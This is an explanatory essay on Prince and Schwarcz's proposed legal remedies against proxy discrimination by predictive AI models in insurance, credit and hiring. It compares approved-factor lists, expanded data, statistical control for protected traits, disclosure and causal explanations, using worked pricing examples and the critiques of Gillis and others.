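# The remedies Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz propose against proxy discrimination by AI

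## Limiting or widening the data a firm may use

Many laws forbid firms to use certain traits, such as race, sex or genetic information, in particular decisions. A predictive model that has no data on one of these protected traits may still find other information that stands in for it. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz examine this problem in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), an article in the Iowa Law Review. They start from disparate impact, the disproportionate harm that a practice can do to a protected group even though it is neutral on its face. In their sense, this becomes proxy discrimination when the practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it has that impact. For example, a shopping habit might help an insurer predict claims only because it is more common among people with a genetic disease.

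Prince and Schwarcz offer lawmakers five remedies. Two of them, an approved-factor list and a duty to give models more data, determine which data a model may use. Prince and Schwarcz treat these two as mutually exclusive because one reduces the data and the other expands it. The other three, disclosure, statistical control for the protected trait and a required causal explanation, set conditions on how a firm uses the data it has. A lawmaker can impose these three together and add them to either of the first two.

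Prince and Schwarcz expect no single remedy to suit every anti-discrimination law. The choice depends on, among other things, how badly proxy discrimination damages the law's purpose and what means of enforcement already exist. They also warn that any intervention will make it harder for firms to reach otherwise legitimate goals, since predictive models are built to find the most efficient predictors. This warning doesn't fit the remedy of making firms collect more data very well, because the extra data may well improve their predictions. The drawbacks of that remedy are the expense of collecting the data and the loss of customers' privacy.

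### Approved-factor lists

Anti-discrimination law usually lets a firm use any variable it does not forbid. Under an approved-factor list, a firm may use only the variables that a legislature or regulator has approved in advance, a change Prince and Schwarcz call "flipping the default". This is appealing because nobody has to foresee which shopping habit or browsing pattern might stand in for a person's health or genes. They acknowledge that the remedy is blunt, because with so few variables AI becomes almost useless compared with ordinary statistics.

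Their main model is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. Insurers selling to individuals and small employers may vary premiums only by family size, geography, age and tobacco use, according to the federal health department's 2013 rule putting the law into effect, HHS's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review*. The list was unchanged in a copy of the statute updated in April 2026, PolicyRisk's *Fair Health Insurance Premiums*. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times what they charge the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times what they charge other people. States may set tighter limits, according to *Market Rating Reforms*, a summary by CMS, the federal agency that oversees these markets.

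Two of the four factors insurers may use, age and tobacco use, are proxies for health. They predict medical costs because older people and smokers tend to be sicker, and lawmakers knowingly allowed them in what Prince and Schwarcz call a considered policy judgment. The other two, family size and geography, predict costs for reasons that Prince and Schwarcz consider unrelated to health. Some neighborhoods are sicker than others, but each state sets its rating areas and every insurer must use them, as CMS explains, so no insurer can draw its own areas to avoid people it would rather not cover. Insurers may not use gym membership, eating habits or medical debt, all of which a model could mine for clues about health. With so little data, an insurer also has few ways to proxy for race or sex.

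California's Proposition 103, which governs car insurance, is more flexible. The statute, as published on FindLaw, ranks three factors in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, the miles driven each year and the years of driving experience. The state's insurance commissioner may add others by regulation if they have a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss". An insurer that uses any criterion without approval commits unfair discrimination. The state's regulations, in the September 2024 version in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, make the three statutory factors mandatory and let insurers choose among the optional ones. Commissioners have approved optional factors such as vehicle type, driver training courses and marital status.

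Prince and Schwarcz like this arrangement because a regulator can make insurers prove that a new factor predicts losses for reasons unconnected with race, income or another suspect trait. But the regulator doesn't have to demand that proof, and the statutory test alone would allow a variable that predicts claims only because it stands in for a protected trait, since such a variable still has a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Whether the approved list excludes proxies therefore depends on the regulator. California's list let insurers rate drivers by sex itself until January 1, 2019, when a new regulation took effect, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019).

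Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that such lists can raise premiums. If insurers cannot use big data to forecast claims, their costs may exceed their revenue, and then premiums rise for everyone in the pool. Prince and Schwarcz say this happened to some insurers under the Affordable Care Act, citing a newspaper report about an Iowa teenager whose treatment cost an insurer about $1 million a month. This one case is weak evidence for a claim about the rating rules in general.

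Rising premiums can set off adverse selection, the tendency of low-risk people to leave an insurance pool when prices do not reflect their lower risk. Suppose 80 healthy people cost an insurer $2,000 a year each and 20 sick people cost $12,000 each. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone about $4,000. If half of the healthy people then leave, the average cost of those who remain rises to about $5,333, so the premium goes up again and more healthy people leave. A duty to buy insurance stops this spiral by keeping healthy people in the pool. Prince and Schwarcz point out that both of their models come from markets where purchase is mandatory, "or at least was intended to be". If the duty to buy does not work in practice, the spiral can still start when insurers are limited to a list of approved factors.

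Politics is a further weakness. In 2018 the Trump administration expanded short-duration health plans, which are exempt from the Affordable Care Act's rating and coverage rules. These plans had covered people between jobs for less than three months. The new rules let them run for up to 364 days, with renewals for up to 36 months, and let insurers price them by pre-existing conditions. This encouraged adverse selection, because healthy people could buy cheaper cover outside the pool. The administration also expanded association health plans, until a federal district court threw out the rules as "clearly an end-run around the ACA". The government's appeal was pending when Prince and Schwarcz wrote.

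Insurers can also obey the list and still sort their customers by designing benefits that sick people will find unattractive or by aiming advertising at the healthy. Prince and Schwarcz cite a report that one insurer used a square-dancing event to attract fit older customers. An insurer that may not use AI to set prices can still use it to choose who sees an advertisement. The Affordable Care Act forbids marketing and benefit designs that discourage people with serious health needs from enrolling, but that ban does not cover short-duration and association plans.

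Prince and Schwarcz call the approved-factor list one of the most effective strategies against proxy discrimination and also the one that is "perhaps the least likely to work". When firms follow the list, their models have little data from which to build a proxy. But the change is so radical that firms have strong reasons to evade it and politicians have strong reasons to undo it. The risk of failure varies, since Proposition 103 has drawn less controversy than the Affordable Care Act.

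Prince and Schwarcz doubt that an approved list would be suitable far beyond insurance of this kind. It fits best where society has decided that everyone should have access to something almost regardless of their traits, and few people think that about jobs, loans or most other kinds of insurance. They answer their own question about extending the model with "likely no in most settings" and name only higher education as a further candidate. A narrower version is possible. In the United Kingdom, an advisory committee reviewed which genetic tests insurers could take into account, an approach that requires review for one sensitive kind of data and leaves the rest alone.

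### The case against approved lists in lending

Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, examines the remedy in consumer credit. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), she argues that regulators should stop vetting an algorithm's inputs and test its outputs instead. Her objections to lists of approved inputs start with who writes them and by what standard.

If the regulator approves every variable that predicts default, the list serves no purpose, since an algorithm can identify predictive variables better than an official can. If the regulator instead approves only what lenders have traditionally used, such as income and the FICO score, the standard American credit score, lenders will still be unable to assess people with little credit history. The FICO score also counts mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, and members of minorities are more likely to be renters. A list of traditional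 variables would preserve that bias, which data on rent could correct.

The regulator might also start from an economic theory of repayment and approve the variables it includes. Robert Bartlett and colleagues have proposed something like this, with a model built on a borrower's debt, cost of borrowing, income, wealth and regular expenses. Gillis replies that lenders usually cannot observe wealth and have to infer it from other data, so somebody must decide by intuition which data really reflect wealth. No one knows whether the theory is complete, either. Research on very small loans in poor countries suggests that people who repay in public may default less often, to protect their reputations, and the model omits this. If the model leaves out more of what drives repayment among minority borrowers than among others, it will misjudge minority borrowers most.

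Gillis argues that requiring a lender to show that each variable is causally connected to the outcome in effect limits it to a list of variables, because it must drop any it cannot justify. If she is right, the remedies are harder to combine than Prince and Schwarcz suppose. If a legislature required more data and also a causal explanation for every variable, the second requirement would partly undo the first.

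Finally, she objects that short lists make predictions worse. She illustrates this with a hypothetical lender, using real mortgage applications from Boston but simulated defaults. The lender trains a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and tests it on 2,000 others. It does this once with the full set of more than 40 variables, with only race removed, and once with a small set of the kind lenders typically use today: income, the ratio of debt to income, and the characteristics of the loan.

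Gillis compares the full set with the short list using the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The full set scores higher. The short list also pushes predictions toward the average, since the lender has fewer ways to tell applicants apart.

The simulation's design almost guaranteed this result. Gillis produced the simulated defaults with a formula that uses about fifty characteristics of the borrower and the loan, so a lender who sees only a few of them is bound to miss part of the pattern. She warns readers not to treat the default figures as real-world observations. The exercise shows how a short list of permitted inputs reduces accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a real lender would lose. A legislator would need to know that before deciding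 whether to accept the loss.

A lender that cannot price an applicant's risk may refuse the loan, and Gillis fears that such refusals will fall on people whom credit markets have long shut out. She cites the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which reported that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. These figures cover all applicants together, so they do not show that the gap between white and minority borrowers narrowed.

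Prince and Schwarcz reply to the point about accuracy by noting that legislators have already accepted some loss of efficiency for the sake of another goal. Proxy discrimination, in their sense, arises only where a law forbids "rational" discrimination, in which the protected trait does help to predict what the firm wants to know. A critic who rejects a remedy because it makes predictions worse is reopening the legislators' decision, and should admit that the law's goals will suffer.

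This seems right for health insurance, which aims to have healthy and sick people share costs, because more accurate forecasts of illness work against that aim. It is less convincing for credit. If worse predictions mean that more minority applicants get no loan at all, the remedy harms the people the law protects, and Gillis argues that restricting inputs could reduce both accuracy and fairness. Prince and Schwarcz themselves doubt that approved lists belong in lending, however, so they and Gillis disagree less than this suggests.

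### Requiring more data

The opposite remedy starts from the idea that much illegal discrimination is a way of saving effort. A firm judges people by their group because finding out what it wants to know about each person would take more work. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a job that tall people do better. An employer that doesn't know applicants' heights could use sex as a rough guide. The law forbids this, so a model might instead use something that reveals sex, such as what people watch on Netflix.

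Giving the model each applicant's height would remove the proxy. Viewing habits predicted performance only because they indicated sex, and sex predicted it only because it correlated with height, so neither adds anything once height is in the data. The original problem is indirect proxy discrimination, in which the protected trait stands in for a measurable cause missing from the data. Statisticians would call it omitted variable bias. In such cases AI may even improve on human practice by making the missing facts cheaper to collect.

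Prince and Schwarcz conclude, however, that wider access to data would almost certainly increase proxy discrimination when the protected trait itself causes the outcome being predicted. The gene for Huntington's disease, for example, almost completely determines who will develop the disease, and no facially neutral variable, meaning one that does not mention a protected trait, can replace it. If an insurer's model is not allowed to use genetic test results, it will use data that correlate with them, such as family medical history or visits to a support group's website, and each additional dataset gives it another proxy.

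Prince and Schwarcz also expect that more data alone won't prevent opaque proxy discrimination, in which the trait stands in for a cause that nobody can yet measure or obtain. For example, young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but care is hard to quantify, so a model without access to sex can improve its predictions by inferring sex from other data. More records of what drivers buy or read would only make that inference more accurate. But a device in the car that counts sudden stops measures care more directly, and Prince and Schwarcz think that models may stop proxying for sex as such data becomes more common. A rule that tells firms to collect the missing measurement is therefore much more likely to work than one that just tells them to collect more data.

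The two remedies, limiting and widening the data a firm may use, seem less opposed than Prince and Schwarcz suggest. Proposition 103 both narrows and improves the data insurers use. It forbids unapproved variables and requires insurers to use driving record, mileage and experience, which are fairly direct measures of what they want to know.

More data can make even indirect proxying worse. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an employer whose model uses race as a stand-in for a history of imprisonment. More data might give the model a better predictor of imprisonment that is unrelated to race, but it might also let the model use race more precisely.

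Evidence from lending is also mixed. Gillis cites research on LendingClub, an online lender whose ratings came to depend less on FICO scores as it used more unconventional data. That fits the idea that new data can reduce the influence of a biased measure, though it does not show that racial gaps in price shrank. She also cites a mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, who predicted that machine learning would bring more people into the market and slightly narrow racial gaps in who gets a loan, but widen gaps in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. The study concerns more powerful models rather than more data alone, but lenders tend to adopt the two together. Gillis concludes that only testing can show what effect a given change will have.

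To be sure of removing indirect proxies, employers, insurers and lenders might need to hold large amounts of social, medical and personal information about everyone they deal with. Prince and Schwarcz are not convinced that removing these proxies would justify the loss of privacy.

"Ban the box" laws offer a test of the idea because they take data away from employers. They stop employers from asking about criminal records on a first job application, where applicants would otherwise tick a box to admit to a conviction. The laws are meant to help people with convictions find work. But an employer who won't hire anyone with a record, and can no longer ask about one, may assume that Black applicants are more likely to have one and reject more of them. Prince and Schwarcz cite work by Agan and Starr, and a 2016 working paper by Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen, for the concern that the laws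 may have widened racial disparities in hiring in this way.

The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a human recruiter can often see or guess an applicant's race, while a model without that information would have to infer it from other data. But the mechanism is the same, and it suggests that hiding a relevant fact can leave a protected group worse off than revealing it.

Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that letting employers see criminal records again shuts out the people with convictions whom the laws restricting access were meant to help. Because imprisonment rates differ so much by race, an employer who rejects everyone with a record will also still reject a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. If the employer cares about the record for its own sake, this is no longer proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it, but it is still a disparate impact, and more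 data does not remove it.

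## Collecting data on protected traits so that models can control for them

A firm could include a protected trait while building a model, then neutralize it before using the model to set prices or make decisions. Prince and Schwarcz consider this approach promising and call the resulting models "ethical algorithms". They also argue that a firm with the right data can check whether a given variable is a proxy for the trait. If the variable predicts the outcome about as well when the trait is also in the model, they say, it isn't a proxy.

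Two economists, Pope and Sydnor, proposed the procedure in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The firm first trains its model on data that include the protected trait. The trait's own weight then captures its predictive power, so the weights on neutral variables reflect only what they predict independently of the trait. The firm keeps those weights when it applies the model to a customer, but it replaces the customer's value for the trait with the population average. Everyone then has the same value, so nobody's race or sex can change their result.

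### A worked example

Suppose a customer's expected claims, in dollars, are 100 + 200s + 50x, where s is 1 if the customer has the protected trait, x is 1 if the customer has some shopping habit, and each is 0 otherwise. Half of the customers have the trait. The habit occurs in 80% of customers with the trait and 20% of those without it.

Customers with neither the protected trait nor the habit average $100 in claims. The trait adds $200 and the habit adds $50. Four in five customers with the habit have the trait, so they average $310 (100 + 160 + 50). Only one in five customers without the habit has the trait, so they average $140 (100 + 40). If the insurer leaves the trait out of its data, the model gives the habit a weight of $170, of which $50 is the habit's own effect and $120 is proxying for the trait.

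With s in the training data, the model recovers the true weights of 200 for s and 50 for the habit. The insurer then sets s to 0.5 for everyone and charges $250 to people with the habit and $200 to people without it. It can't delete s at this stage, because it would then charge $150 or $100 and collect far less than it pays out.

| Pricing rule | Premium with the habit | Premium without it | Average premium | Gap between the groups' average premiums | Average pricing error |
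|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the trait | $310 | $140 | $225 | $102 | $64 |
| Control for the trait | $250 | $200 | $225 | $30 | $100 |
| Leave out both the trait and the habit | $225 | $225 | $225 | $0 | $115 |

The pricing error is the difference between a customer's premium and their expected claims. Controlling for the trait produces larger pricing errors than doing nothing about proxy discrimination, but smaller ones than also banning the model from using the habit. Larger errors make adverse selection more likely. A customer with neither the trait nor the habit costs the insurer $100. The controlled model raises their premium from $140 to $200, which gives them more reason to leave.

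Regulators can also use the comparison as a test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that if a variable's weight shifts when an analyst puts the protected trait back into the model, the shift is direct evidence of proxying. In this example, the weight on the habit falls from 170 to 50.

The remaining gap of $30 is disparate impact without proxying. The habit itself adds $50 to claims, and it is more common among people with the trait. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues constructed a case in which neutral variables fully explain the claims and the protected trait adds nothing. Pricing on those variables involves no proxying, yet it fails three popular tests of fairness between groups. One of these, statistical parity, requires prices to be independent of the trait. An insurer might therefore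 have to drop a variable that a competitor could keep, because the variable happens to correlate with the trait among its own customers. A legislature that wants to close the remaining gap would need a different remedy and would have to accept such results.

### Evidence and actuarial refinements

Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system. This American program scores unemployment insurance claimants by how likely they are to use up their benefits, and refers those at risk to services that help them find work, according to Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007). Pope and Sydnor concluded that their method can eliminate proxy effects while preserving accuracy that would be lost by banning the contentious variables.

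The economist John Zhu reviews this study and two later ones in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (2025). Zhu writes that together they show the disadvantaged group will probably be accepted at a higher rate under the method than under a model without data on group membership. These results assume a fixed population, so they don't show how people would respond to the new rule.

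Premiums cover claims in the worked example because the trait adds the same $200 to the claims of everyone who has it. If people with both the trait and the habit cost a further $100, the controlled premiums become $300 and $200, which average $250. But 40% of customers have both, so claims average $265 and the insurer loses $15 per customer.

Lindholm and colleagues address this shortfall in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022). Their formula, which they describe as essentially the same as Pope and Sydnor's procedure, calculates a customer's price at each value of the trait, then averages those prices, weighting them by each group's share of the whole population. A model without the trait in effect averages them too, but weights them by each group's share among customers with similar data. For a smoker, it uses the proportion of smokers who are women, so smoking becomes a proxy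 for sex.

Averaging the prices is also safer than entering an average value for the trait. If women are 45% of customers, a decision tree that codes women as 1 and men as 0 may treat a customer entered as 0.45 as a man.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented health insurance portfolio in which women claim more often than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. If the insurer ignores sex, it expects 0.229 claims per smoker. The formula lowers this to 0.200 and raises the figure for non-smokers from 0.176 to 0.184. Women's share of the total cost falls from 47.8% to 45.7%, although they account for 53.6% of claims. The insurer's prices now cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. It can make up the difference by adding the same amount to every premium, raising every premium by the same percentage, or giving women slightly more weight in the average.

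A law that told insurers to control for sex would therefore let them choose between different prices. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another formula. In one of its examples, the riskiest customers pay more than even the best estimate for men, who are the riskier group.

The formula also requires data on every relevant combination of traits. If one variable is a degree from a girls' college, the insurer has no men with that degree to estimate a price from, so it must drop the variable or extrapolate.

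Controlling for a protected trait does not inherently favor disadvantaged groups. Lindholm and colleagues note that swapping the labels for men and women in their portfolio would make men the beneficiaries. If members of a protected group cost less to insure than others, proxies may have been lowering their prices, and controlling for the trait would remove that discount.

### Unstable weights and biased records

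This approach assumes that the model correctly estimates the weight on the protected trait. Gillis's *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (2024) tested that assumption by predicting loan defaults with American mortgage data and German credit data. It used a lasso, a method that penalizes large weights and so shrinks the weights on weak variables or drops those variables. When two variables contain much the same information, a lasso may keep either one.

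The lasso models differed in whether they included race or sex and in how much weight it had. When Gillis then entered the same value of the trait for everyone, these inconsistencies led to meaningful differences in outcomes and in the gaps between groups. In an earlier summary of the mortgage experiment, *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), Gillis reported that even small amounts of noise changed which variables the lasso selected.

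If a lasso dropped s in the worked example because x already carried much of its information, the model would have no coefficient on s to neutralize. The insurer would have followed the procedure and would still charge something close to $310 and $140.

Gillis also has a more basic objection, which is that a prediction algorithm is designed to forecast efficiently, so its weights needn't describe how race or sex really relates to default. The Pope-Sydnor method requires weights that describe this relationship.

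Gillis's results are good evidence against applying the method to an ordinary lasso when the variables overlap heavily. They are weaker evidence against the method in general, since a firm could stop the software from dropping the trait or train a separate model for each group, but neither step guarantees stable weights on the other variables. Prince and Schwarcz had already warned that the procedure could become immensely complicated for the kinds of models AI produces, and that regulators might lack the expertise to tell whether a firm had performed it correctly or manipulated it. Gillis's results make that worry more serious, because even an honest firm could end up with a poor correction.

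Another difficulty is that the records may be biased. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho applied the method to food safety and restaurants in a 2018 article and cautioned that it might be unsuitable in some settings, particularly where a disparate impact results from bias. Prince and Schwarcz reply that they are concerned with a different problem, in which the protected trait is statistically linked to the outcome the firm wants to predict.

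That answers the objection under their definition, but a firm's data may contain both problems at once. Suppose supervisors rate women lower than equally good men. If the supervisors take the same amount off every woman's rating, a model that includes sex will assign that amount to sex, and the method will remove it. If they instead mark down part-time workers, who are mostly women, the bias will stay in the weight on part-time work.

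Zhu is more optimistic, based on a model in which discrimination can be self-fulfilling. In it, employers expect fewer qualified applicants from one group and hold that group to a higher standard. Its members then have less reason to acquire qualifications, which confirms the expectation. Requiring employers to accept both groups at equal rates can leave this cycle in place, but requiring them to average their predictions over the groups with fixed weights, as Pope and Sydnor do, eliminates it. Zhu finds that this largely holds even with biased outcome labels and unrepresentative samples. The result is theoretical, however, applies to accept-or-reject decisions, and doesn't address Gillis's unstable weights.

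A lender that trains its model on past loan decisions might consider a more generous correction from *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024). This method trains the model on all the data, including prohibited traits, and then changes a denial to an approval wherever the prohibited trait was the deciding factor.

### Obtaining the data

To control for a trait, a firm must know who has it. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), compare ways to find out. Asking people probably gives the most accurate answers, but many will decline. Paying staff to label people from photographs or text can fill the gaps, but it is less accurate and costs too much for large datasets. Inferring traits by algorithm is cheap and common, but it carries the greatest risk of error and lets a firm classify people without their knowledge.

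Once a firm has the data, it can use them to discriminate. Prince and Schwarcz worry that measuring how well a trait predicts claims or performance, as the procedure requires, may tempt a firm to use the trait deliberately. They also suggest that measuring people by race or health could offend their dignity in a way that hidden proxying does not, because most people never learn that a model has used a proxy against them. Andrus and Villeneuve note another reason for companies to avoid the data, which is that they may expose themselves to legal liability if they discover discrimination and have no plan to correct it.

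A third party could hold the data instead. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, propose that an insurer send its neutral data and claims records to a trusted organization that holds a deliberately blurred record of each customer's trait, for instance one with some answers changed at random. A single answer then reveals little about the person, but a statistician who knows how often answers were changed can still estimate the pattern for each group. Zhang and colleagues also provide a method for cases where that rate is unknown.

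This protects customers' privacy but does less to reduce the insurer's temptation to discriminate. In the basic version of the procedure, the organization returns the predictions for each group along with the final prices, so the insurer still learns how much the trait matters. A regulator could prevent that by allowing the organization to return only the final prices.

To stop a model from using a proxy, an insurer needs data on the particular trait that the proxy stands in for. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership of the group would probably stop predicting claims if the model also included each applicant's genetic risk. If the model included race but not genetic risk, membership would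 predict claims as well as before.

Employers cannot lawfully assemble the training data that this method needs. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids them to discriminate on the basis of genetic information and, with narrow exceptions, to request, require or buy it. Repealing the ban on collection would not be enough, because many people have never had a genetic test, and some of the most harmful variants are so rare that even a large employer would have few cases from which to estimate a weight. This is unfortunate, because statistical control could, in principle, remove this kind of proxying, while adding more neutral data cannot.

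European law has allowed more use of such data. As Andrus and Villeneuve describe it, the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, in effect lets firms collect data on race, religion or sexuality only under strict conditions of meaningful consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. Providers could process sensitive data, including genetic data, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not work, and to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. Pope and Sydnor's method could fit these terms fairly well, since a firm needs individual data on the trait only while it trains the model. But the exception did not require anyone to control for protected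 traits.

### Using race to remove racial bias

Prince and Schwarcz doubted that American law would allow the procedure. If a legislature required it, they wrote, a challenger could argue that the government was forcing private firms to discriminate based on sensitive traits. That argument has looked stronger since June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The ruling concerned universities and did not decide how a private lender or insurer may build a model, but a statute requiring firms to use race would have to satisfy the same constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

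The case against the procedure is that a firm classifies people by race when it trains the model, and does so to change who pays what. Some scholars who want to save such methods have accepted that the methods need special justification and have tried to defend them as a form of affirmative action. That defense is much harder to make after the 2023 ruling.

The law professor Pauline Kim rejected its starting point a year before the ruling, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that many ways of taking race into account are not discrimination and so need no special justification. Employers, for example, lawfully collect demographic data and try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Building a model also involves many choices. Several models may predict equally well while treating individuals differently, and no one is entitled to the result a particular one would have given.

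In the worked example, a customer with neither the trait nor the habit pays $200 under the controlled model instead of $140, and might complain of losing $60 because of race. On Kim's reasoning, the customer had no right to the $140 price, which was lower only because not having the habit suggested not having the trait. Kim considers giving a model access to race when it makes predictions a separate and harder legal question. Pope and Sydnor's procedure is easier to defend on this point because it enters the same value for everyone when predicting, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same result.

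The ruling may even give the method a use, because the Court left universities free to consider how race has affected an applicant's life. *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA* (2025) gives the example of a Native American applicant who has gained courage by overcoming discrimination. A university may value that courage, but a dishonest one could use it as a cover for considering race itself. At least where a model makes the decision, statistical control separates the value of courage from its use as a proxy for race, because it measures how well courage predicts success once race is in the model too. A university or a court would need data on race to measure this.

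The published version of the article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy. It would leave plaintiffs to propose less discriminatory alternatives, provided they can get the data to test them.

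## Requiring firms to disclose results and explain their variables

Statistical control requires a firm to rebuild its model. A lighter alternative is to make the firm report how its existing model affects protected groups. For example, an employer might report the share of disabled applicants it hires, and a lender might report the average interest rate it charges Black borrowers. Prince and Schwarcz think such disclosure would help expose proxy discrimination but probably needs to be combined with a stronger remedy.

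### What disclosure reveals

The reports would reveal disparate impact, which is a wider category than proxy discrimination. Regulators, litigants and researchers could still use them to decide where to look for proxy discrimination. It always produces a disparate impact, so investigators could ignore models without one. Prince and Schwarcz also expect the impact to be largest where the protected trait is most closely linked to what the firm wants to predict.

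Prince and Schwarcz imagine two large employers that use AI to decide whom to interview and hire. One provides generous health insurance, and the other has its employees buy their own, perhaps with a contribution toward the cost. If the first employer hired substantially fewer people who had undergone genetic testing, they would find this "highly suggestive" of proxying for genetic information, because that employer saves money by avoiding people with genetic conditions.

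The comparison is only suggestive because the employers may differ in other ways. They might recruit from different age groups or regions, where genetic testing is more or less common. The first employer's model may also predict something unrelated to health costs. A model trained only on sales figures is not rewarded for avoiding people because their conditions are expensive, whoever pays for their insurance. The suspicion is much stronger if the target variable, meaning the outcome the model predicts, includes health costs, so a disclosure law should probably require firms to report the target variable too. GINA's ban on requesting genetic information would probably stop the employer from collecting the figures for this comparison itself.

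The insurer in the earlier worked example charges $310 to customers with a shopping habit and $140 to those without it. It would report a gap of $102 between the average premiums of people with and without the protected trait, and statistical control removes $72 of that gap. If the habit itself added $170 to claims at another insurer and the trait added nothing, that insurer would charge the same two prices and report the same $102 gap without any proxying.

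Investigators could tell the two insurers apart by their average claims. People with the trait pay $276 on average at both, but they claim $340 at the first and $276 at the second. The gap between claims and prices at the first insurer means the trait predicts something the model's variables don't capture, so any variable correlated with the trait is probably standing in for it. A law requiring firms to report outcomes as well as prices would therefore give investigators a better lead.

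### Who sees the data

Prince and Schwarcz leave open whether firms should report to the public or only to regulators, and whether anyone can anonymize the data well enough to protect people whose membership in a protected group is private. Explaining an algorithm can conflict with trade secrets and privacy law, and the system would cost money to run.

They think lawmakers can overcome these difficulties because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 already does something similar. It requires most American mortgage lenders to report and publish information about their loans and applications, including locations, interest rates and each applicant's race, sex and income. Researchers have used the data to identify lending practices with a disparate impact, as well as redlining, a form of intentional proxy discrimination in which lenders refuse to serve mainly Black neighborhoods. The Act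 is a more reassuring precedent for race and sex than for genetic information, which many people do not know about themselves and would not want made public.

Gillis proposes a test that avoids some of these problems. Once the lender has chosen its data and algorithm, the regulator applies the resulting pricing rule to its own set of hypothetical borrowers and judges whether the price differences between groups amount to discrimination. The regulator can do this before the lender makes any loans, because an automated pricing rule exists before anyone applies. The regulator can also withhold its dataset so that the lender can't tailor the model to it.

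Under this arrangement, the lender would not have to publish its model or ask its customers about their race. But the regulator's dataset must contain every variable the model uses. Income and debt are easy enough to include, but shopping habits or the type of phone a borrower owns are much harder.

Disclosure alone mainly makes the public more likely to learn which firms are proxying. Prince and Schwarcz say that the effect would then depend on bad publicity, new scrutiny from regulators or new legal theories. The reasons a firm discloses may also be poor ones. American law requires lenders to disclose the main factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, but Grimmelmann and Westreich point out in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017) that a score based on the phase of the moon would satisfy this rule.

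### Asking for a causal story

Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring firms to convince regulators or others that the variables they use are causally connected to the target variable. Predictive models find correlations without explaining them, which is one reason they end up using proxies.

Prince and Schwarcz illustrate this with life insurers that analyze photographs of applicants' faces. An insurer might use a model that predicts higher mortality for people with stained teeth, which suggest smoking, and charge them more. If mortality differs between Black and white policyholders, the model might also use skin color or hairstyle. The insurer could easily explain the use of stained teeth. It could also explain baggy eyes, because they suggest a lack of sleep, which may shorten people's lives. But Prince and Schwarcz think it would "stretch the imagination" to find a theory of how a hairstyle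 affects mortality.

Stained teeth do not themselves shorten an applicant's life, but the insurer has to provide a chain of causes that connects the variable to the outcome without passing through a protected trait. A statute would need to state this requirement. Otherwise, an insurer could justify using visits to a Huntington's disease support group's website by explaining that visitors are more likely to carry the gene that causes this fatal disease. That explanation is causal, but it describes the proxy discrimination that Prince and Schwarcz want to prevent.

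Prince and Schwarcz ask for a plausible story instead of proof because causation is hard to establish, particularly inside a complex algorithm. They add that assessing a story for every variable would be "Herculean", since some models use more than 70,000, so regulators might ask only about those the model relies on most.

Some models don't show which variables matter. A model trained on photographs may learn which faces are good risks without showing that it used hair or teeth. In such cases, Prince and Schwarcz would use disclosure or statistical control to find the features most correlated with protected traits, and ask the firm to explain those. These may not be the features with the most weight in the model, so a regulator would ideally check both sets of features.

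Even so, a short list can miss proxying that is spread over many variables. In the lending simulation described earlier, Gillis removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority borrowers shrank but did not disappear. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in risk, but the variables can also reveal race together even when none does so alone.

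### Can a causally linked variable be a proxy?

Prince and Schwarcz write that a variable causally linked to the outcome "cannot be acting as a proxy for a protected trait". This is too strong. In the worked example, the shopping habit adds $50 to claims, so the insurer could truthfully give a causal explanation for using it. But its model prices the habit at $170, and the other $120 comes from the habit acting as a proxy. A regulator who asked only whether the habit affects claims would approve the variable without noticing that most of the $170 comes from proxying.

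A regulator can't tell from a firm's causal explanation alone whether it justifies the size of a variable's weight, but can find out by adding the protected trait back into the model, at least where the weights are stable. So a causal requirement is useful for catching variables that are only proxies, like the hairstyle, but variables that both stand in for the trait and help predict the outcome in their own right need statistical control as well.

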